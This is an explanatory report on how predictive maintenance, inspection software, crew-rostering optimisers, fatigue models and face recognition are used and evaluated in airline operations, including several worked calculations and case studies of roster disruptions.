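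The researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged at least 10% of the pre-fault flights, then measured its precision, the share of flagged flights that came before a fault. The best model's precision averaged 60%, ranging from 29% for a compressor fault on the Boeing 787 to 100% for a sensing-line fault on the Airbus A320. Among models trained only on normal flights, the best averaged 23%, which suggests that even a few labelled faults are valuable.

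By the 8% rule, an airline could profit from an alert that is right only 29% of the time. However, the test was easier than real service because Lin and colleagues left out flights made 100 to 500 flights before a fault, to separate healthy aircraft from deteriorating ones. Software in service has to judge those flights too. The 10% target also applies to flights rather than faults, so a model could meet it by flagging many flights before a few of the faults and none before the rest.

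*Aura* (2026) describes a system in live use at China Southern. In just over two months, it monitored 13,000 flights without a false alarm. On 31 December 2025, it raised an alert for a failure that maintenance records later confirmed. Boeing estimates that one such detection saves an airline about $50,000.

Aura did less well on recorded flights. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on up to 5% of normal flights, it detected 62.5% of the Boeing 777 faults, 34.5% of those in the A320's left system and 41.4% of those in its right system. Every detection rate reported for the 777, including those of other models, is a multiple of one-eighth, so the researchers probably had only eight fault samples for each side of the aircraft.

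A 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 650 false alarms in 13,000 flights. The live system produced none, so it probably used a much stricter threshold, which would also tend to miss more faults. One confirmed alert is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many faults the system missed.

False alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare, because any alarm system that wrongly flags even a small share of healthy periods can produce more false alarms than real ones. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a model flagged 98% of the anomalies in one set of simulated engines and only 3.4% of the healthy periods, but just 20% of its alarms were real because anomalies made up only 0.8% of the data.

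Airlines' own figures often look better. In Air101's *Delta TechOps expanding predictive maintenance capabilities with new Airbus partnership* (2019), Delta, which also sells maintenance to other airlines, claimed a success rate of over 95% for its failure predictions. This probably means that over 95% of the parts it removed because of a prediction were faulty. If so, the figure leaves out failures that Delta didn't predict, and an airline can achieve a high rate by acting only on the clearest cases.

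### Parts with no fault found

Sometimes a repair shop tests a part that an airline removed because of an alert and finds nothing wrong. The industry calls this "no fault found". The alert may have been false, the part may fail only in the cold and vibration of flight, or the fault may be elsewhere. Several of the faults in Lin and colleagues' data were in sensing lines, which can make a working valve appear faulty. If technicians replace the valve, the shop will find nothing wrong with it, and the sensing line will still be faulty.

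Acting on alerts can save an airline money even if some of the parts it removes are healthy. Suppose 60 of every 100 removals are justified, each justified one saves the $50,000 that Boeing estimates, and each needless one costs $20,000. The airline saves $3 million and wastes $800,000. But the needless removals also use up spare parts and technicians' time, and they make engineers less willing to believe the next alert. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that repair companies were still adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

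Repair shop results are the best check on a prediction, but they can be hard to match to the original alert. Sindewald and colleagues therefore propose judging alerts first by how often airlines accept and complete them, then calculating precision and detection rates only for the alerts that score worst. This is practical for thousands of alerts, but if engineers routinely accept a bad alert, it will score well and won't be checked more closely. Acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy here, as it was for controllers' conflict advice.

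### Extra alerts, earlier repairs and skipped inspections

The authority of a prediction depends mostly on what happens to the scheduled inspections.

| Use of the prediction | Scheduled inspections | Effect of a missed fault | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra alert | All remain | The next inspection may find it | Staff check a healthy part |
| Earlier repair | All remain | The next inspection may find it | Staff replace a healthy part |
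| Maintenance credit | Fewer, or none | It may remain until the part fails | Staff do an inspection they would otherwise have skipped |

An airline might do maintenance early simply to save money. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) gives the example of an airline that removes a brake with 5% of its wear remaining, although the manufacturer's alert level is 2%. The airline does this because waiting would make the overhaul more expensive. The brake is still safe at 5%, and if the software fails to send the early alert, the manufacturer's limit still applies.

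A maintenance credit allows a prediction to replace an inspection or lengthen the interval between inspections. Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* gives the example of engine bearings, which shed metal into the oil as they wear. Magnetic plugs collect the metal, and technicians inspect the plugs every 100 engine flight hours. If the manufacturer adds a sensor that monitors the debris continuously, it might extend the interval to 500 hours, eliminating four of every five inspections.

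Suppose a damaged bearing takes 200 hours to fail after it starts shedding metal, and inspecting the plugs always reveals the damage. If technicians inspect the plugs every 100 hours, they find every damaged bearing before it fails. Now suppose the sensor immediately detects 95% of damaged bearings, and technicians inspect the plugs every 500 hours. Of the 5% that the sensor misses, only 40% will be inspected within the 200 hours. The other 60%, or 3% of all damaged bearings, will fail before an inspection.

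Yet the average time that a damaged bearing runs undetected falls from 50 hours to eight, so the new arrangement looks better on average even though it allows failures that the old one prevented. Once an airline has a credit, a missed fault therefore matters more than a false alarm, which leads to an extra inspection. The missed fault can go uncorrected because the inspection that would have caught it no longer takes place.

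### Getting approval for a credit

Regulators and industry have a procedure for deciding which scheduled maintenance tasks a new aircraft needs. The international board that oversees it, the IMRBPB, added a step for health monitoring and revised that step in *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021). According to Rajamani, specialists first define the ordinary inspection, then consider whether monitoring can replace all or part of it.

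Helicopters have carried vibration monitors for decades, but no such system had yet been certified for credit under the board's separate helicopter policy, according to minutes published by EASA from 2022 or later. The helicopter industry group had little interest in the newer procedure because it excluded failure categories 5 and 8, which cover failures that affect safety, and most of the monitored parts fell under those categories.

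In the United States, the manufacturer must first obtain design approval for the monitoring system. Under FAA guidance, the manufacturer should classify how serious a failure of the monitored system would be, then set standards for the data and its analysis. Ground computers should meet integrity and accuracy requirements equivalent to those for the rest of the process, because a computer error can hide a fault just as a broken sensor can.

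The airline then needs its own authorisation and must notify the FAA at least 90 days before it starts using the credit. It must train its staff and plan for missing data, which may mean returning to the manual inspection. The airline remains responsible even if a contractor runs the software. Monitoring cannot replace a "required inspection item", a task so important to safety that a second qualified person must check it. Alerts that do not affect airworthiness need no FAA authorisation.

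Some airlines without a formal system for auditing their maintenance must also report faults that the monitor missed, and faults that it detected but the shop could not confirm. Reports of missed faults are particularly valuable because an airline cannot learn about them from its alerts alone.

*Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), published by the engineering body SAE International, offers designers a checklist for both onboard and ground equipment. Its principle is that the more serious the consequences of a failure, the more reliable the monitoring must be. Rajamani stresses that the checklist is a guide and that designers must still follow existing safety rules. Developers will also need to show that they trained and tested machine-learned monitors properly, a problem common to all AI in aviation.

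Boeing plans to extend the health monitoring option in the 787's maintenance programme to its older widebodies, and then to all its aircraft as far as each one's equipment allows, according to a FlightGlobal article that Boeing paid for.

### Inspecting engines and airframes with cameras

Many faults leave no trace in sensor readings, so people have to look for them. Technicians thread a small camera called a borescope into the engine and examine the blades for cracks, dents and burns. Software can search the same images, mark possible damage and measure it. The inspector then compares the measurement with the limit in the manual. If the limit is 5 millimetres and the software can be wrong by half a millimetre, a reading of 4.8 doesn't settle whether the blade can stay in service. As with bag scanners, an inspector who sees only the images the software marked cannot catch damage in the images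 it left unmarked.

Regulators have been more willing to let machines photograph aircraft than to let them judge an aircraft's condition. The FAA has allowed Delta to add drone inspections to the maintenance manual for its entire mainline fleet, according to Aviation Week's *MRO Memo*. The drones photograph a narrowbody aircraft in less than 90 minutes and a widebody in under two hours. But in April 2026 the aviation investor Stephen Snyder said that regulators may not yet be comfortable with leaving borescope inspections to AI. He suggested first using it to document an engine's condition when an airline returns it to a leasing company, where disputes can cost six or seven figures (Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO*). Mistakes in that work would cost money but wouldn't return a damaged engine to service.

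Engine makers are investing in automated inspection anyway. *Safran Opens AI Centre of Excellence in Singapore for MRO* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Safran is setting up a subsidiary in Singapore for automated digital inspection. GE Aerospace is also developing AI-enabled inspection, and credits AI forecasting with cutting the time an engine spends in the shop by about five days (The Pioneer's *GE Aerospace taps AI to cut engine maintenance turnaround time* (2026)). That figure is the company's own and measures speed, so it doesn't show how well the inspection software works. To judge that, airlines would need to know what share of real cracks the software finds, especially small ones.

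### Searching manuals and drafting instructions

Maintenance manuals run to tens of thousands of pages, and the right procedure can depend on the individual aircraft and the parts fitted to it. The software company webAI claims that, for an engine change, its language model cut the time spent searching 34,000 pages of manuals from 16 hours to 20 minutes, according to AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026). No independent test of such tools on maintenance work appears to be public, and the claimed time saving doesn't show how often the answers were right.

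The risk depends on what the model produces. If it only points to a page, the technician can read the approved text and check that it applies to the aircraft. A summary or work instruction that it writes may leave out a warning or give the wrong torque for a bolt, and the mistake may look as authoritative as the rest. A safer design would copy safety-critical values from the current manual, link each step to its source and have an engineer approve the draft before use.

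Delta uses AI to help technicians find information, and has built an agent that assembles warranty claims from purchase orders and maintenance records. Alice Belcher, Delta's head of predictive engineering, told Aviation Week that specialists had spent 80% of their time finding information and 20% negotiating, and that the aim is to reverse that split. Claims are a sensible place to start, because an error in one can cost money but doesn't change the aircraft.

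### The engineer's judgement and signature

The engineer who signs off a repair certifies the work but not the prediction that prompted it. After a valve replacement, for example, the engineer confirms that staff fitted the new valve properly, and need not know whether the old one was about to fail. The FAA notes that technicians may see no sign of the problem behind an alert, so airlines may need to change how they document such work.

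Under a credit, monitoring data can replace a physical check. For example, an engineer might use the data to confirm that a system works instead of opening a panel to test it. The FAA requires whoever makes that decision to hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. But staff who use the data to lengthen an inspection interval may not need one, because they act under the airline's own certificate. In Rajamani's example, the credit eliminates four of every five plug inspections, which removes four chances for a technician to notice something wrong and for an engineer to refuse to sign.

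Ryan Kee, who oversees maintenance at the US airline CommuteAir, worries that staff who always get answers from a tool will not learn to understand them. Belcher replies that machine learning has been part of Delta's normal work for almost a decade and simply gets information to people faster. Both may be right, since a tool that saves experienced engineers time searching may also deprive trainees of practice. The plug inspections have the same problem. Technicians who examine a fifth as many plugs will have less experience recognizing normal wear, and they will need that experience most when the debris sensor fails and the airline has to go back to inspecting plugs every 100 hours.

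## Building crew rosters and estimating fatigue

Nobody can work out by hand whether a better monthly roster exists for thousands of pilots and cabin crew, so a crew planner can't check the software's roster the way an engineer can check a maintenance prediction by testing the part. Planners can change the roster, but every change has to fit around other assignments, so they usually adjust the software's draft instead of starting again.

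### Covering every flight exactly once

Airlines usually build rosters in two stages. They first group flights into pairings, sequences that one crew can fly, starting and ending at its home base. They then assign the pairings to individual crew members, along with leave, training and periods of standby, when they must be ready to work at short notice.

The first stage is a set-partitioning problem. Each possible pairing *p* has a cost *cₚ*, which covers wages and hotel nights in the Air France version described in *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (2017). Let *yₚ* be 1 if the airline uses the pairing and 0 if it doesn't. The software minimises the total cost

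Σ *cₚyₚ*

on the condition that, for every flight, the values of *yₚ* for the pairings that contain it add up to exactly 1.

Suppose an airline has four flights and four legal pairings.

| Pairing | Flights covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 5 |

Only two combinations cover every flight once. A and B together cost 11, while C and D together cost 9, so the software chooses C and D. If a planner bars D because it is too tiring, C can't be used either, because no other pairing covers just flights 2 and 3. The airline then has to use A and B, which cost 2 more.

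The planner could instead add a fatigue penalty to the cost of D. A penalty of 1 raises the total for C and D to 10, which is still less than the total for A and B, so a crew flies the tiring pairing anyway. The penalty changes the plan only if it is greater than 2. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much extra the airline will pay to avoid fatigue.

### Searching millions of pairings

A month's schedule can contain thousands of flights, which can form many millions of pairings. Column generation avoids listing them all by starting with a small set and adding others only if they might lower the total cost.

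Suppose the software starts with only A and B. It gives each flight a price, which is roughly what covering that flight adds to the total. The prices of flights 1 and 2 must add up to 5, and those of flights 3 and 4 to 6, so one possible set is 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3. The software then searches for legal pairings that cost less than the combined price of their flights. C costs 4 and D costs 5, and each covers flights with a combined price of 5.5, so the software adds both, solves the problem again and finds the plan that costs 9. It repeats these steps until no legal pairing costs less than the combined price of its flights. The answer may still include fractions of pairings, such as half of each of two that overlap, so a further search must find a plan that uses only whole pairings.

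Machine learning mainly speeds up this process. *Flight-connection Prediction for Airline Crew Scheduling to Construct Initial Clusters* (2020) describes a model that predicts which flights a crew will take one after another, giving the optimiser a better starting point. In *Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (2026), a learned model guides the search for new pairings and selects which to add. Both this method and ordinary column generation solved all 103 airline test problems, which had 132 to 1,013 flights each. Researchers are also trying to speed up the assignment stage, as in *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025).

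According to *HeuriGym* (2025), learned methods are already integral to commercial crew planning software from Jeppesen and Sabre. As long as conventional software still checks every pairing against the duty rules, a bad prediction may waste time or money but won't produce an illegal pairing.

### Legal limits on duty

The EU's main daily limit applies to the flight duty period, which runs from when a crew member reports for work until the engines stop after the last flight. The table shows some of the basic limits in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 83/2014* (2014) for crew whose body clocks match local time.

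| Start of duty | 2 flights | 4 flights | 6 flights | 8 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00–05:14 | 12 hours | 11 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 06:00–13:29 | 13 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours | 10 hours |
| 15:00–15:29 | 12 hours | 11 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 17:00–04:59 | 11 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |

Airlines can plan longer duties under certain conditions, such as extra rest. Total duty may not exceed 60 hours in any 7 days, 110 in any 14 or 190 in any 28. Before a duty that starts at home base, crew normally get at least 12 hours of rest, or as long as their previous duty if that was longer.

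Software can check the daily limits while it builds pairings, but it can't check the cumulative limits until it knows who will fly each pairing. Two pairings with 32 duty hours each may both be legal, yet the same pilot can't fly both within seven days, because the total of 64 hours would exceed the limit.

The United States has a similar system. The FAA's *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* sets separate limits on duty and flying time. For a two-pilot crew, the daily duty limit ranges from 9 to 14 hours, depending on the start time and number of flights.

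Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025), in *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, evaluated the European limits for EASA. They found the basic design sound, since high fatigue became more likely with longer duties and with more flights. But high fatigue was still common on long duties that complied with the rules. When crews flew overnight for more than 11 hours after time-zone changes had left their body clocks in an unknown state, the estimated chance of high fatigue near the end of the last flight was close to 70%, though this estimate was based on few observations.

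Roelen and colleagues nevertheless warned that tighter general limits could be ineffective, because fatigue depends on how several factors combine. One of the strongest factors was how much people had slept in the previous 24 hours. The law can require an airline to leave time for sleep, but pilots may still be unable to sleep during that time, for example in a noisy hotel in the afternoon.

### Calculating sleepiness from a roster

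Fatigue models try to take account of what simple duty limits leave out. Most combine a person's recent sleep, the time since they woke and the daily rhythm of the body clock. One of the best documented is the Three Process Model, which Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2014), in *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations*, tested on aircrew. Its third process is grogginess after waking, but predictions got worse when the researchers included it. Without that process, the model for someone who is awake is

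*S* = 2.4 + (*S*₀ − 2.4) exp(−0.0353*h*)

*C* = 2.5 cos(2π(*t* − 16.8)/24)

predicted sleepiness = 9.83 − 0.46(*S* + *C*)

Here *S* is the alertness left after *h* hours awake, *S*₀ is its value on waking, and *C* is the effect of the body clock at time *t* (in 24-hour time). The result is a score on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Researchers often treat 7 or more as high fatigue.

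Suppose a pilot wakes at 08:00 after a good night's sleep, with *S*₀ at 14. At noon the predicted score is 3.7. If the pilot is still awake and flying at 04:00, it is 7.2. Time awake accounts for about 2.0 points of the increase and the body clock for the other 1.5.

This calculation uses a known waking time, but an airline builds a roster before it knows when the crew will sleep, so the software also has to estimate their sleep times. In Ingre's study, people were asleep for 79% of the time that the original model predicted they would be, and for 12% of the time that it predicted they would be awake.

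### How accurate the predictions are

Ingre and colleagues collected 8,040 sleepiness ratings from 136 aircrew, mostly pilots. For ratings in the home time zone, predicting each person's ratings from their own average would give a typical error of 1.66 points. The model reduced this to 1.42, and adjusting the timing of the body clock in the model, partly according to whether people called themselves morning or evening types, reduced it only slightly further, to 1.36.

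People also differed consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points. One person in ten was, on average, at least 1.07 points sleepier than the prediction for the group. If the model predicts 6 for a flight, those people would typically be above 7. The participants were volunteers, and some of the researchers worked for Jeppesen, which sells crew planning software.

Other models have had mixed results. According to the review *Sleep, time, and space*, Powell and colleagues tested one called SAFE on data from 324 airline pilots. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the pilots' own fatigue ratings but only 0.57 with their reaction times. SAFE also overestimated fatigue in the morning and underestimated it in the evening.

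A Brazilian study of the widely used SAFTE-FAST software had much less encouraging results. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* (Rodrigues, Furlan and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's scores with 216 aircrew members' ratings of their own fatigue and sleepiness. When a person's sleepiness rating was one point higher, the software's was only 0.125 points higher on average. The software also failed to predict the evening rise in reported fatigue, possibly because its main fatigue score doesn't account for workload.

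Even a good model would leave some mismatch, because two people with the same roster can feel very different. Each participant also gave only one rating, and several of the researchers belonged to aircrew associations, which have an interest in tighter limits. The software did better on group averages. The pattern in its estimates over four periods of the day was consistent with the rate of pilot errors recorded in 155,327 hours of flying at a Brazilian airline. This supports using a model to compare types of duty, but not to decide whether a particular pilot is fit to fly.

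### Limits that become targets

Leaving spare time does not improve an optimiser's score unless planners include a reward for it. If the limit is 13 hours and a duty of 12 hours 50 minutes saves a hotel night, the software will tend to choose that duty. Any delay of more than ten minutes then takes the crew past the limit.

European law only loosely guards against such planning. An airline must change a schedule if actual duties exceed the maximum more than 33% of the time during a season. If the 12-hour-50-minute duty exceeded the maximum on 30% of days, this rule wouldn't require a change. The captain would regularly have to decide whether to extend the duty, although EASA's *Watch for Fatigue* warns airlines not to use that discretion as a buffer for "overly optimistic planning".

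Using a predicted fatigue score as a pass mark causes a similar problem. If an airline accepts only duties with a predicted sleepiness score below 7, a duty that scores 6.9 passes and one that scores 7.1 fails. But if the errors that Ingre and colleagues found follow a bell curve, about 60% of crew members would rate themselves at 7 or above on the first duty, compared with 64% on the second. To keep that share down to 10%, the pass mark would have to be about 4.4, which would rule out much normal flying.

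The optimiser also makes the model's errors matter more. Suppose two duties would both produce an average sleepiness of 7.2, but the model predicts 7.5 for one and 6.9 for the other. If the limit lies between those predictions, only the duty whose fatigue is underestimated can enter the roster. Over thousands of duties, the optimiser will tend to select such duties without anyone intending it. A model that was accurate on ordinary rosters may therefore underestimate fatigue on rosters optimised against its score. If it underestimates fatigue in the evening and ignores workload, evening duties with many short flights will score especially well.

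Rodrigues and colleagues recommend against relying on the software alone to rule out fatigue. They propose extra limits for any seven-day period, including 44 duty hours and 15 flights. In 7,149 Brazilian rosters from 2023, only 6.7% of seven-day periods exceeded any of the proposed limits, so adopting them might require little change to rosters. However, an optimiser could plan up to these limits too, and weeks with exactly 15 flights might become more common. Airlines would need to keep collecting fatigue ratings after the change, particularly for duties close to a limit.

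### The authority to extend or refuse a duty

Planners can bar a pairing, assign it to someone else or add spare crew. A published roster stands unless somebody changes it, and the captain and crew have some formal authority to do so.

In the EU, the captain can extend a duty by up to two hours if something unforeseen happens after the crew reports for work, or three if the crew includes extra pilots. The captain must first ask the crew how alert they are. If circumstances could lead to severe fatigue, the captain must shorten the duty, lengthen the rest period or do both. The airline must not punish captains for how they use this discretion, and it must report extensions of more than an hour to the regulator.

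In the United States, an extension before take-off needs the agreement of both the captain and the airline. The limit is again two hours, and the FAA's *Flight duty period extensions* allows an extension of more than 30 minutes only once before a longer rest. One airline's policy treated all shorter extensions as preapproved, but the FAA replied that the captain and the airline must agree to each one.

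The FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026) tells inspectors to look at why an event was unforeseen. If an airline fails to check a weather report that clearly shows a severe storm, the storm may be unforeseen, but that failure was within the airline's control, and the airline must take corrective action within 30 days. Inspectors could apply the same reasoning to a roster that leaves ten minutes for delays on a route that often runs half an hour late.

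Each crew member also has a duty to decline work when unfit. A guide from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, points out that European law bars crew members from duty if their alertness is already in doubt. This gives a tired first officer the formal authority to stop a flight that the software, the planners and the captain have all accepted, at least until the airline finds a replacement.

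### Whether crews feel free to refuse

Many crew members do use this authority, but often reluctantly. Australia's accident investigation agency, the ATSB, surveyed commercial pilots in 2016. In *Fatigue experiences and culture in Australian commercial air transport pilots*, it reports that more than 90% had a formal process for withdrawing from duty because of fatigue, and about a third had withdrawn at least once in the past year. Those who did generally felt uncomfortable about it and, except for pilots of medical flights, thought it left a bad impression with management.

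In Europe, a 2023 survey commissioned by the European Cockpit Association found that over 60% of pilots had some concern about the consequences of refusing to extend a duty (TravelDailyNews). Nearly one in five had extended duties at least twice in the previous four weeks, although the power to do so is meant for exceptional circumstances. Nearly 7,000 pilots took part (ETSC, *Summer pilot fatigue campaign raises alarm over safety risks*).

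A later Ghent University study, *Evolving social challenges for aircrew and the need for regulatory response* (Jorens and Valcke, 2025), reached similar conclusions. Unions and employers' organisations distributed its anonymous survey. Garside (2025), in *Cost-cutting and tired crews weaken airline safety*, reports that many of the 6,900 participants felt pressured to hide tiredness or too intimidated to challenge management.

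People with complaints may be more likely to answer such surveys, and "some concern" can cover anything from mild unease to fear of dismissal. The percentages may therefore be too high for aircrew as a whole. In an older survey of 7,239 European pilots, about half said their airline did not take fatigue seriously, but the vast majority did not feel they had to take risks that made them uncomfortable (LSE). The Australian results are harder to dismiss as campaigning because the agency that collected them represents neither pilots nor airlines.

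Pilots' reluctance to refuse duties also affects the data airlines use to judge their rosters. If tired pilots fly without reporting their fatigue, a duty that the model wrongly scored as safe will appear to have worked well. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* therefore calls for reporting without fear of negative consequences, and describes duty limits as a baseline that is not enough by itself.

### Rebuilding a roster during a disruption

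When an airline cancels flights, crews end up in the wrong cities, and some use up their legal hours while they wait. Software then has to find legal replacements within minutes or hours, and it needs accurate information about where everyone is and how long they have worked. If cancellations arrive faster than staff can update that information, the software assigns crews using outdated locations and hours.

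A slow recovery may come from bad software or from too few crew members. An airline could tell which afterwards by reconstructing where every crew was and giving the optimiser unlimited time. If a legal roster could have covered the flights but the software didn't find it in time, the software or its data were at fault. If there was no such roster, the airline needed more crew or fewer flights. No such test appears to be public for the three major disruptions at Southwest, Delta and IndiGo.

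Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days after winter storms in December 2022, stranding more than two million passengers (ch-aviation). Its recovery took unusually long because of problems with a crew-scheduling system, according to Fortune (2024). The US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty for other failures, such as poor customer service, late notice of cancellations and slow refunds. Southwest agreed to the penalty without accepting the department's findings.

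Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* explains that the disruption overwhelmed the airline's staff and automated messaging, which led to the first two of these failures. The department also closed its investigation into Southwest's holiday schedule as part of the settlement, so the penalty doesn't establish how much of the disruption came from crew software and how much from an overambitious schedule.

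On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta's system for matching crews to aircraft failed, according to the Miami Herald. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Webster (2024) reports in *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* that Delta returned to normal four days after most other carriers. Other airlines faced the same update, so it can't fully explain Delta's extra delay, although airlines differed in how heavily they relied on the affected computers.

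The US Department of Transportation closed its investigation of Delta in June 2026 without a penalty. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the disruption cost the airline $500 million and affected 1.3 million customers. The department concluded that Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. The investigation concerned how Delta treated its passengers, so its outcome is not an assessment of the crew system.

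Officials published findings about the rosters themselves only in the IndiGo case. On 1 November 2025, India increased pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and limited their night landings (Free Press Journal's *DGCA Panel Submits Confidential Report On IndiGo Crisis*). The extra rest alone cut the remaining hours in a pilot's week from 132 to 120, or by 9%. An airline with spare crew could absorb that cut more easily than one whose rosters were already close to the limits.

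IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between 3 and 5 December. The Indian regulator's inquiry found "over-optimisation" of operations, poor preparation for the new rules, inadequate software support and weak management (Business Today, 2026). It also found that IndiGo had designed rosters "to maximise duty periods", leaving little time to recover from delays (Scroll). The regulator fined the airline 222 million rupees and required a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees tied to reforms, according to The Wire.

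The full report is confidential (Business Standard), so the public can't see which software deficiencies the inquiry found or how much they mattered. But the published findings put much of the responsibility on management. Managers, not the optimiser, decided how many pilots to hire, how much spare time to leave and when to prepare for the new rest rules. Better software might have revealed the shortage earlier, while IndiGo still had time to recruit pilots or sell fewer tickets. The government cut IndiGo's winter schedule, which reduced the number of crews the airline needed, whatever software it used.

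## Face recognition at check-in, boarding and borders

A face recognition system takes only seconds, and its result usually takes effect at once, whereas a crew planner can revise a roster for weeks before anyone flies it. Staff deal mainly with the passengers the software rejects. If it accepts a passenger, the gate opens, often without a staff member comparing the passenger's face with the passport.

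### From a photograph to an open gate

A camera takes one or more pictures of the passenger. Software finds the face and checks whether it is sharp, evenly lit and turned towards the camera. Some systems also check whether the passenger is holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. If the picture isn't good enough, the system takes another or sends the passenger to an agent.

A neural network then converts the picture into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Its developers have trained it on many photographs, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The system compares the new template **a** with a stored template **b**, often by calculating

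*s* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Real templates usually contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If the live picture gives (0.6, 0.8) and the passport photograph gives (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.96. A stranger's photograph that gives (1, 0) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the passport photograph as a match and rejects the stranger's. The operator has to test the system on many pairs of photographs to find out how often decisions at a given score are wrong, because a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that both pictures show the same person.

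Those tests measure two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so it stops more impostors but also sends more genuine passengers to an agent.

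The false match rate can make a system look safer than it is, because testers usually calculate it from random pairs of people, whereas someone who borrows a passport will choose one whose photograph looks like them. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, lists telling twins apart as a separate test.

### One passport or a gallery of passengers

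In one-to-one matching, the system compares the passenger's face with a single photograph, usually the one stored in the passport's chip. In one-to-many matching, it searches a gallery of photographs for the passenger's face. This may remove the need to show a document, but it gives the system more chances to make a false match.

If a gallery contains *N* people and the person at the camera is not one of them, the chance of at least one false match is

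1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

If the comparisons are independent and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000, a stranger has a 0.3% chance of matching somebody on a flight with 300 passengers. In a gallery of one million people, the stranger would match ten people on average, and at least one false match is almost certain. To reduce that chance to 0.3%, the operator would need a false match rate of about three in a billion, and a threshold that strict would also reject more genuine travellers.

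Boarding systems therefore search only the people booked on the flight. Even then, a stranger is about 300 times more likely to get through than if the system compared them with a single passport. The comparisons also aren't fully independent. Relatives often travel together and look alike, so a stranger who matches one is more likely to match another.

Most people at the gate belong on the flight. If all 300 passengers board, the system compares each of them with the other 299 passengers' photographs. At the same rate, these 89,700 comparisons would produce about 0.9 false matches. These usually do no harm, because the system can choose the photograph with the highest score, which is normally the passenger's own. The risk is greater if that photograph is missing or very old.

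US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) builds its galleries from passenger lists that airlines send before departure. The photographs come from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border crossings, according to the Federal Register's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure From the United States* (2025). CBP receives no list of people who cross a land border on foot, so it compares each person with their own travel document when possible.

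### Four systems in use

Face recognition has different consequences in different places, and travellers don't always have a choice about using it.

| System | What a match decides | What follows a failure | Can a traveller decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US checkpoints | The traveller's identity, before security screening | An officer checks the traveller's identity | Yes |
| US exit checks | The passenger's identity, before boarding | A gate agent checks the passport, and CBP may investigate | Only US citizens |
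| EU Entry/Exit System | That the traveller is the person on record | A border officer makes further checks | No |
| Digi Yatra, India | That the gate can open | Staff check identity and boarding pass | Yes |

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, uses both kinds of matching. Its document scanners compare a traveller's face with the photograph on their identity card or passport. By early 2025 it had more than 2,100 scanners with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. Passengers in its PreCheck programme can instead use Touchless ID, which searches for their face in a gallery of photographs that passengers have already given the government. TSA says they can opt out at any time. Separate software selects passengers for extra screening.

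In October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP and TSA, issued a final rule that extended the US exit checks beyond tests and lets CBP photograph every departing non-citizen, including children. CBP had already tested the checks at 57 airports, according to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025). A non-citizen who refuses to be photographed may be violating the terms of their immigration status.

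At some gates, a match also replaces the boarding pass. When there is no match, the gate agent should check the passenger's passport by hand. CBP officers are not normally at the gate, but an enforcement team gets an alert on a mobile device and can come to question the passenger or take fingerprints. On arrival in the United States, a match only establishes who the traveller is, and a CBP officer still decides whether to admit them.

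The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short visits to the 29 countries of the Schengen area. On a traveller's first visit, officers record a facial image and four fingerprints. The agency eu-LISA stores this data in a central system, according to its *Entry/Exit System successfully connected across Europe*. On later visits, officers only need to confirm that the traveller matches the record. A traveller who refuses to give the data can't enter.

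The EES started in October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Entry/Exit System*. Registration takes 70 seconds on average, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU border system replaces passport stamps with biometrics*. At that rate, registering 200 new visitors from one aircraft takes almost four hours of staff or kiosk time, or about 23 minutes with ten desks working without a break. If a second aircraft lands ten minutes later, its passengers join the same queue.

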